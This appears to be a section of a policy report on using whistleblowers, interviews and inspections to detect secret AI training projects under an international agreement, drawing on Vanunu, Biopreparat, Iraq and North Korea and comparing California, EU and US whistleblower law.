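The Sunday Times put Israel's arsenal at 100 to 200 warheads, well above most earlier estimates, as Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair* notes. Outside analysts today usually estimate about 90, so the newspaper's figure may well have been too high. Vanunu knew how the plant worked, but experts had to infer the number of weapons from his account of production.

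Before the article appeared, Israeli agents kidnapped him in Italy. He spent eighteen years in prison, eleven of them in solitary confinement, according to Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle-Blower*.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but gives no agency the power to inspect. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover story. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians.

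In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The outbreak made Western governments suspicious, according to the National Security Archive, but the true cause remained hidden.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Spectator (1993) reported that a Russian deputy foreign minister later called the program "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union."

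Secrecy rules also limited what the defectors could reveal. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow the most important decisions, which military and political leaders made. Pasechnik could describe his own institute in detail, but he knew much less about how the armed forces planned to use its products.

### The argument that large projects leak

People often argue that a state could not keep a large AI project secret because somebody would talk. The argument needs five premises:

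1. A large forbidden project needs many people.
2. Many of them know enough to recognize the violation.
3. Each of these people has some chance of disclosing it in a given year.
4. These chances are independent, so one person's silence doesn't make another's more likely.
5. Somebody able to act receives the disclosure in time and believes it.

If *N* people know about the violation and each has a yearly chance *p* of disclosing it, then over *t* years:

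chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵗ

If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one of them reports it within three years is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If each person's yearly chance is 0.01 percent, the total falls to about 26 percent.

| People who know, over three years | Yearly chance of 0.1% each | Yearly chance of 0.01% each |
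|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 300 | 59% | 9% |
| 50 | 14% | 1.5% |

Frontier models have so far taken hundreds of people to develop. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation, such as those who build and maintain data centers. A secret project might need fewer people, particularly if it copied published methods.

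Even fewer people may understand what they are working on. Suppose a government employs 1,000 people on a forbidden model but tells 950 of them that it is a registered weather model. Only 50 people then know of the violation. If each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance per year of disclosing it, the chance of a disclosure within three years is 14 percent, compared with 95 percent if all 1,000 knew.

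A project may also finish before anyone discloses it. By the MIRI draft's figures, 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. Even if 1,000 people knew of the run, the chance of a disclosure in that time would be only about 3 percent at the higher rate. Obtaining the chips would take longer, which would give people more time to come forward. They could also report the run afterwards, but that would be too late to prevent the model from being trained.

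### Estimating the rate of disclosure

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods. Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated the rate per person from that.

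| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person | Chance for 1,000 people over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 1% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 1% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 52% |

The last column uses Grimes's rates in the formula above, which differs slightly from his. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable," but at his lowest rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure.

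He chose that rate to favor the conspirators. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about the program. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would give a rate 100 times higher. At that higher rate, a project with 1,000 informed people would have a 71 percent chance of exposure within three years.

Other errors make Grimes's rates too high. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that became public. Including those that never did would lower the average, but nobody can count them. Hagen also objects that the Tuskegee study deceived its subjects from its start in 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years, not 25. This correction lowers the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

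Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen gives several counterexamples. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, revealed in 2006 that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before the press reported on it in 1972.

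Biopreparat allows another rough estimate. If 5,000 people knew its purpose and one defected after 14 years, the rate was one disclosure in 70,000 person-years, or about 14 per million person-years. At that rate, a secret project known to 1,000 people would have a 4 percent chance of being exposed within three years. The Soviet Union watched its scientists closely and rarely let them travel, so a more open country would probably have a higher rate.

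The chance of exposure for the same project ranges from 1 to 71 percent, depending on which of these figures is used. Because the range is so wide, a government can't treat the absence of whistleblowers as good evidence that a rival is complying.

### Shared fear and loyalty

The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, but colleagues face the same threats and often share the same beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone in a project of 1,000 people has a yearly disclosure rate of 0.2 percent, and an even chance that fear has reduced everyone's rate to zero. The average rate is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a disclosure within three years is about 50 percent instead of 95 percent. Adding more people would hardly raise that chance, because in the second case none of them would talk.

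A state that plans to cheat can choose loyal people, keep them under surveillance and punish anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a determined effort of this kind might defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews.

However, an AI researcher who believes that a forbidden model could escape human control has a personal reason to report it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), the lead author of the MIRI draft, expects that if governments made the restricted research a crime, the total effort devoted to it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. A ban that deterred most researchers would also make it harder for a secret project to recruit, and anyone who turned down an offer would know that the project existed.

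### When AI systems do the work

AI companies are trying to automate much of their own research. If they succeed, a secret project may need far fewer people. With fewer people aware of the violation, disclosure would be less likely.

Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. But close surveillance of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than that of people, so an agreement could allow more of it. This would help monitors at declared companies, but it would not help them find a project they don't know about.

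Even if AI systems do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, such as the leaders who order the work and the crews who build and repair the data center. They also suggest that an agreement could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government could have this training removed or skipped, but whoever did that could become a whistleblower.

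Human sources are also less useful for small projects, which show fewer of the physical signs of a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less attention. Research on new methods can be smaller still. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A few people could do such work in an ordinary office, though they would need more chips to test whether their ideas still worked at a large scale.

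### Interviews as a treaty tool

Interviews can help even when no whistleblower comes forward, because an interviewee may reveal something by accident. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviewers can question colleagues separately about details they are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who signed for a delivery of servers, and compare the answers.

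Employees can also help without knowing that anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer might notice that a cluster she used for six weeks is listed as idle. This would partly overcome a project's secrecy rules, because she would not need to know what the hidden work was for.

Junior staff sometimes reveal what their superiors want to hide. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. At the one in Siberia, a technician told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory worked with smallpox, and more senior staff then denied it.

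During the 1990s, Iraqi officials known as minders sat in on UN inspectors' interviews with scientists, and inspectors often suspected that the minders had also prepared the answers. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad to do so. Many scientists still asked for a witness or a tape recorder. In March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, reported that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. He added that undue influence was hard to rule out inside Iraq.

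After the American-led invasion later that month, search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Many of the scientists who denied having any had therefore told the truth. But inspectors could give little weight to their denials, because a frightened scientist with something to hide would have said the same. Minders can help a dishonest government hide weapons, but they can also harm an honest one by making its scientists' denials less credible.

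Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. If that means having an official in the room, it would repeat the problem in Iraq. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* instead proposes neutral locations and guarantees of safety. To protect the host's secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list. Employees could then tell their employer if an interviewer asked other questions, so no official would need to listen.

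### Lie detection

Interviewers can't rely on their own judgment to spot a liar. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. Lying can change these, but so can an honest person's fear of failing the test. A 2003 review by the US National Research Council considered an imaginary group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies, and assumed the polygraph worked better than the reviewers thought likely in practice. If the examiners set it to catch eight of the ten spies, it would also flag nearly 1,600 honest employees. If they set it to flag only about 40 honest employees, it would miss eight spies.

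Scher accepts that polygraphs have not proved reliable for screening, although the CIA and the NSA require them for their staff. He would still fund research into better methods and use weak results as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues agree that a reliable lie detector would make interviews much stronger, but they do not recommend developing one because governments could abuse it. A government could also use it to test its own citizens' loyalty and find whistleblowers.

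On present evidence, inspectors would learn more from comparing what people say with records and other people's accounts than from polygraph tests. They should not treat a polygraph result as proof of either compliance or a violation.

### Checking an insider's report

Some reports are false. An employee may want revenge or a reward, and a defector who depends on the host government has a reason to make his knowledge sound valuable. A rival state could also send a false whistleblower to provoke an inspection of a site it wants to learn about. An Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented mobile weapons laboratories that the United States cited in its case for war.

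Insiders can also be honestly wrong. An engineer who notices an unfamiliar training run may not know that the company declared it months ago.

A report can be true even if its source has a bad motive. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group that wanted to damage the government in Tehran correctly reported a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Monitors therefore need to check the claim itself. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging invented reports by paying rewards only for allegations that someone else can confirm.

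The Sunday Times had good reason to be careful with Vanunu, since it had published forged diaries of Adolf Hitler three years earlier. Hounam, the reporter, recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that an error would have had severe consequences for him and the newspaper. According to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986), American and British nuclear scientists questioned Vanunu closely, and his photographs confirmed much of what experts had suspected. Inventing technical details that fitted both the photographs and the physics would have been much harder than memorizing a story.

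Some defectors' claims were harder for experts to check. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, confirmed and extended Pasechnik's account of the institutes. But his claim in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax rests much more heavily on his word.

The most useful report about a hidden data center would contain details that others can check, such as an address, a delivery date or the serial numbers of some chips. Monitors could look up the address in the register, examine archived satellite images from when the building went up, and ask the manufacturer who bought the chips. They would have to phrase their questions carefully, because asking about one particular room might reveal who had talked.

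Suppose monitors think there is a 1 percent chance that a certain building contains a hidden cluster. An employee then reports one, and the monitors judge that such a report is 20 times as likely if the cluster exists as if it doesn't. The chance rises to about 17 percent, enough to justify further checks but not an accusation. A second report of the same quality from someone with separate knowledge would raise it to about 80 percent. If the second person had only heard the story from the first, the chance should stay at about 17 percent.

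## Protecting whistleblowers and receiving their reports

An engineer who knows the address of a hidden cluster and some of its serial numbers still has to find somebody who will act on them, and she may pay heavily for speaking. A program for receiving such reports needs five things:

- A defined subject. Insiders have to know what they may report. If the rules cover only crimes, an engineer must work out the law before she speaks. If they cover everything, complaints about bad managers may bury the report about the cluster.
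- A recipient with authority and clearance. Whoever reads the report must be able to send someone into the building. If the project is classified, the reader also needs permission to hear about it, because otherwise the insider may commit a crime by speaking.
- Secrecy for the reporter. Leaving out her name does little good if only three people knew what she reported.
- Protection or a reward. She may lose her job, her shares and her career in the field, so the program has to prevent those losses or make up for them.
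- A duty to follow up. Otherwise officials can hear a report and carry on, as they did for years after Peter Buxtun complained about the Tuskegee study.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips lead to. It paid out about $600 million in 2023, which implies fines of about $2 billion or more, according to Baker and colleagues. It received more than 18,000 tips that year and paid 68 people, so an office that invites reports needs enough staff to sort them.

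The value of a reward set at 10 to 30 percent of a fine depends on the size of the fine. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act offers rewards, but their penalties show how much the amounts could differ. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, less than many frontier engineers earn in a year. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, which would give a reward of €60 million to €180 million.

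### The law in California, the EU and Washington

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | in force since January 1, 2026 | covers AI Act reports since August 2, 2026 | US bill, not enacted |
| Who has protection | mainly employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former staff | current and former employees and independent contractors |
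| What they may report | catastrophic risks and violations of the act | actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | violations of federal law involving AI, serious dangers left unaddressed, and security lapses that expose advanced AI to theft |
| To whom | state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |
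| Remedy for retaliation | court orders and legal fees | compensation and temporary relief under national law | reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act has two tiers of protection. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the act. Only "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The institute finds it unclear who belongs to this group.

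The danger must also be very large. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

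California's act requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the company must update the employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to show it to that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The act requires less follow-up on reports made to the attorney general, who may pass them on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

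The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive works through national laws. Scher and colleagues point to recital 172 of the AI Act, which extends the directive to people who report breaches of that act. The directive protects a reporter who had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true, even if it turns out to be wrong. If her employer then harms her, it has to prove that it acted for a reason other than her report. The recipient must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months what it has done, though an outside authority can take six months in justified cases.

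In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened its own online reporting tool. Insiders can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office's staff can send them questions through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not yet protect people who reported violations of the AI Act.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the American bill in May 2025, and LegiPlex's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists an identical bill in the House. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed the Senate bill still in its first committee in June 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, includes only one enacted law, on intimate images published without consent. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors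 will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give a highly paid engineer the strongest remedies of the three. She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and if she had no final decision after 180 days, she could ask for a jury trial. If her employer fired her from a job paying $1 million a year and she won after two years without work, she would get her job back and $4 million in back pay, twice what she had lost, plus interest. No contract could take these rights away, including one that required her to go to arbitration first.

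### A contractor and an unreported training run

Suppose a technician works for a company that maintains cooling equipment at an AI developer's data center. The chips run so steadily for weeks that she suspects a large training run, and an engineer's careless remark suggests the developer has not reported it to any regulator. She does not know of any law the developer has broken.

SB 53 would not protect a contract technician who disclosed an unreported training run, because legislators dropped contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A technician on the developer's own staff would have little more protection, because SB 53 does not require developers to report training runs and her job would not make her a covered employee. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents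 to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but an unreported run is not by itself a critical safety incident, and SB 53 would not stop an employer from firing either technician for reporting it.

In the EU she would have a much better chance. The directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If she had reasonable grounds to think the run was that large and the developer had missed the notification deadline, she could report it to the AI Office and still be protected if she was wrong. She would be safer if she learned of this rule before reporting, because she must reasonably believe that her information concerns a breach. She would probably not be protected if the run was smaller or if the developer never offered the model in the EU.

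The American bill covers contractors and does not require the reported conduct to be illegal. But she would have to reasonably believe that the developer had failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger," and an unreported run is not obviously dangerous. She might meet this standard if she had also heard that the model could help design a pathogen. The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would stop the cooling company from dismissing her but might not stop the developer from banning her from the site.

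American trade secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016 it has shielded employees and contractors from lawsuits if they confidentially tell a government official about a suspected violation of law. Someone who discloses a training run that the developer was not required to report might not qualify.

Of the three, only the EU rules could protect her today, and only if the training run was large enough. An AI agreement could close much of this gap by requiring training runs to be reported, because what she suspects would then be a violation. The national laws that implement the agreement would also have to cover contractors.

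### Cases at AI companies

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focused on illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's contracts had discouraged staff from going to federal regulators. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns that October.

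The open letter's argument has influenced legislation, since both SB 53 and the federal bill protect some reports of danger where no law has been broken. Restrictive contracts remain part of the case for the federal bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deters current and former employees from speaking out. It also reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill.

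Retaliation can also be difficult to prove. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent the board about weak protection against foreign theft. The company, which had accused him of leaking information, denied this. His memo appears to be the kind of warning about theft that the federal bill would cover, but a court would still have to decide why he was fired.

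In March 2024 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in a letter that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. He had raised the problem inside Microsoft for months, and after he went public the company blocked some of the prompts he had listed. Neither he nor Aschenbrenner was reporting hidden chips, so their cases are weak evidence of whether these channels could expose an undeclared cluster.

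Requirements to publish figures on the use of the new channels are only starting to take effect. From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers behave well or that their employees are afraid to report.

### When the state is the violator

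When a state secretly breaks a treaty, its prosecutors and often its courts answer to the violator. Existing laws are of little use to whistleblowers in that situation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The EU's AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, and the EU's whistleblower directive does not override rules on classified information. The American bill protects only "lawful" disclosures and does not include international inspectors among the permitted recipients.

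No treaty protected the chemist Vil Mirzayanov when he revealed in 1992 that Moscow had developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. Russia was preparing to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention at the time. The authorities jailed him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. According to Scher and colleagues, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor nuclear safeguards would protect an informant from her own government.

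*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. Its estimate that such programs are feasible within a year seems realistic for a promise of asylum but optimistic for the channels, because encryption protects a message in transit but not a whistleblower whose computer has a back door or who is filmed while typing.

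Baker and colleagues therefore propose meetings in person:

1. The host sends relevant employees at regular intervals to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit lasts equally long, so a long conversation does not give a whistleblower away.
2. The inspectors ask each visitor privately about possible violations.
3. The visitor reads the declarations about her own work on a computer that the host has loaded. Representatives of both sides watch over the room but cannot see the screen.
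4. The inspectors take only a hash from the computer, to confirm that she saw the same declarations that the host gave them.
5. She may describe a violation and say where to look, but she may not hand over models, data or code.

Interviewing 2,000 employees for half an hour twice a year would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one interviewer's working year. The chip manufacturer TSMC and the cloud company AWS each have around 100,000 employees, so interviewing either workforce on the same schedule would take more than fifty interviewers. Baker and colleagues would mainly invite the employees most likely to know of a violation.

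The host draws up the list of visitors and will not volunteer the staff of a secret project. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and ask visitors questions that someone in their position should be able to answer. An impostor might also confess. These checks work best at companies that the inspectors already know. A government could keep all of a secret project's staff off the list by recruiting people with no public record and housing them at a military base, though its suppliers might still send someone who knew about the base.

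MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed legal protection. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith provide credible information about actual, attempted or planned violations, as well as their family members and close associates. The technician from the earlier example would qualify if her evidence was credible and the agreement required the developer to declare the run. Parties could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison whistleblowers or cancel their visas, and would have to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Any nondisclosure agreement that prevented a report would be void. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement and could lead to sanctions or the loss of AI hardware.

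Other clauses of the draft undermine this protection. The technical body would have to keep a whistleblower's identity secret except where disclosure was strictly necessary, but it would also have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese cluster, the Chinese government would see the report and might be able to identify her from the details. It could then use its veto in the Executive Council to block a challenge inspection. The draft needs to withhold such reports from the accused government at least until inspectors have reached the site, and to allow inspectors to be sent without that government's vote.

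### Espionage charges, abuse and trade secrets

The draft also protects people who report to another party, so the engineer could bypass the technical body and go straight to Washington. But most governments would call this espionage. The same rule would require the United States not to prosecute an American who told Beijing about a secret American cluster, and it is hard to imagine the Senate accepting that. Immunity for reports to a joint body, limited to an agreed list of facts, would be easier to ratify. Baker and colleagues expect governments to see a formal program of this kind as more legitimate than spying and to cooperate with it more willingly.

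A government can still charge a whistleblower who has legal immunity with a different crime, such as tax fraud. She may be safe only after she has left the country, so an offer of asylum has to include a way to leave. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted," but Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to ensure that AI whistleblowers qualify.

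A government could also abuse asylum to recruit a rival's best researchers. Two American precedents in the MIRI paper were partly intended for this kind of recruitment. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other high technology. The paper quotes an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If even ten of them claimed asylum in a rival country, that country could gain more from their knowledge than from their reports. Parties could reduce this problem by settling whistleblowers in a third country that does not develop frontier models.

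Baker and colleagues list payments among the possible incentives for whistleblowers, but the MIRI draft does not specify any because they could look like paying citizens to betray their country. A treaty violation by a state also produces no fine from which to pay whistleblowers a share, so the parties would have to set up a fund in advance.

How much a report threatens trade secrets depends on its subject. A report can expose a hidden cluster without revealing how anyone trains a model. Reporting forbidden research without revealing secrets is much harder, because the evidence may be the method itself. An inspector who learned enough to confirm the violation would then also learn the technique the agreement was meant to suppress.

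## How undeclared weapons programs were found or missed

Monitors who suspected a secret nuclear weapons program have most often used several channels together. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria all hid nuclear work from the IAEA, which eventually learned of it. In 2003, by contrast, American intelligence agencies reported weapons in Iraq that did not exist.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1995

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store of nuclear material, all at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. They had access to little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*).

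Iraq was working on a bomb in the rest of Tuwaitha and at several other places. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the effort cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a weapon. The twice-yearly inspections detected none of this because they checked the declared material, which Iraq had in order.

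In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors to any site. Iraq's April 27 declaration left out its enrichment plants and its weapons center at Al Atheer, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

The first team arrived in mid-May. At Tuwaitha, Iraqi crews had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, wrecked some of them further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the evidence. Iraq said it had made transformers at a second site, Tarmiya, but the inspectors saw rows of identical electrical cabinets and signs of a power supply far too large for making transformers.

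Right after the inspectors left, still without an explanation for what they had seen at Tarmiya, satellite photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs that they had buried outside Tuwaitha. Around the same time, information surfaced about an Iraqi program using calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had used calutrons for its first bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient. Veterans of that project studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

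A second team went to look for the magnets in late June. Guards at one military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. After new information indicated that it was at another camp, the team went there unannounced. Guards again blocked the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, some of it uncovered.

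On July 7, 1991, with the Security Council threatening further action, Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. According to the Iraq Inquiry, it still called this a "peaceful nuclear programme." In September, inspectors acting on an intelligence tip found papers from the weapons project in two buildings in Baghdad, which contradicted that claim. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a parking lot for days to try to get the papers back. In October, Iraq admitted that it had built the Al Atheer site partly for weapons work.

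Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* credits a combination of satellites, defectors and inspections with revealing Iraq's nuclear program. Satellites showed where to look, but only inspectors on the ground could photograph the magnets and read the progress reports. The inspectors also had powers that Iraq would not have granted if it had not just lost a war.

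Even with those powers, inspectors missed a crash program to get material for a bomb for four years. Iraq had begun it after invading Kuwait in 1990, and planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. The agency's visits were six months apart, so Iraq might have done much of the work before anyone counted the fuel again. The IAEA concluded that the program could have given Iraq the material sooner than its own enrichment plants could. Inspectors learned of it after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. The Iraqi government didn't know what he would reveal, so it released a mass of information itself, including some about the crash program, and blamed him for having withheld it.

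Some tips were wrong. In February 1992 inspectors searched a site in Salah al-Din province for a suspected underground plutonium reactor, and the IAEA reported that they found no underground facility.

By 1998 the agency had what it called a "technically coherent picture" of the Iraqi program and saw no sign that Iraq could still make a significant amount of bomb material. It warned that finding no sign of banned work did not prove that none existed, and that Iraq had probably kept documents and sample components.

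### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

In North Korea, inspectors got their first lead from a site the government had declared. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed its inspection agreement until April 1992, nearly five years past the deadline. The following month it declared seven sites, including a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) reports that North Korea showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, in a single operation in 1990.

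The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste, and by July 1992 the results contradicted this account in two ways. One was a matter of dates. Plutonium always contains some plutonium-241, which slowly decays into americium-241. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock:

share of plutonium-241 decayed after *t* years = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/14.3)

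About 5 percent of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 within one year of separation, 9 percent within two and 13.5 percent within three. Plutonium from a single separation operation should therefore give a single date, but the North Korean samples indicated several operations. Outside analysts have since described three, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The other contradiction was that the plutonium product and the traces of plutonium in the waste had different mixes of isotopes. The mixes should have matched if both came from the same fuel, so North Korea seemed to have waste from plutonium that it had not shown to the inspectors. The IAEA could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms, and only kilograms would be enough for a bomb.

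Examining more waste might have settled the question. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures near the declared plant that looked like waste stores. North Korea had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. Officials briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and saw what appeared to be a one-story building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level.

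The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the argument that followed. North Korea said the sites were military and the agency had no right to use information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already raised doubts about the declaration, so it couldn't ignore what it knew about the sites. This reply was strong because the case for a visit did not depend on trusting American intelligence.

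The IAEA formally requested a special inspection on February 9, 1993. Its board backed the request on February 25, and on March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, eleven months after North Korea's declaration, the board found the country in breach of its inspection agreement. North Korea blamed one discrepancy on an IAEA calculation error and another on experimental solution that staff had moved into the waste tank (DPRK, 1995). Samples from the two sites could have tested that explanation, but North Korea did not allow them.

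In May 1994 North Korea also destroyed the other main source of evidence. Measurements of its reactor's fuel rods could have shown how long the reactor had run and whether operators had replaced fuel earlier. The IAEA wanted to select and measure rods as they came out, but North Korea removed them so quickly and in such disorder that nobody could reconstruct the reactor's history. A deal with the United States that October froze the plutonium program but postponed inspection of the waste sites for at least five years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 before they had seen the sites, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

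### The Additional Protocol

On paper, the IAEA had always been allowed to check that a state's declaration was complete. In practice it could do little beyond the places the state had declared. The discoveries in Iraq embarrassed the agency and its members, and they changed the system over the next six years:

- In 1992 the board confirmed that special inspections could go to undeclared places.
- The same year, it asked states to describe a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. The standard rule had allowed them to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.
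- Member states began to pass satellite images and other intelligence to the agency, as in North Korea.
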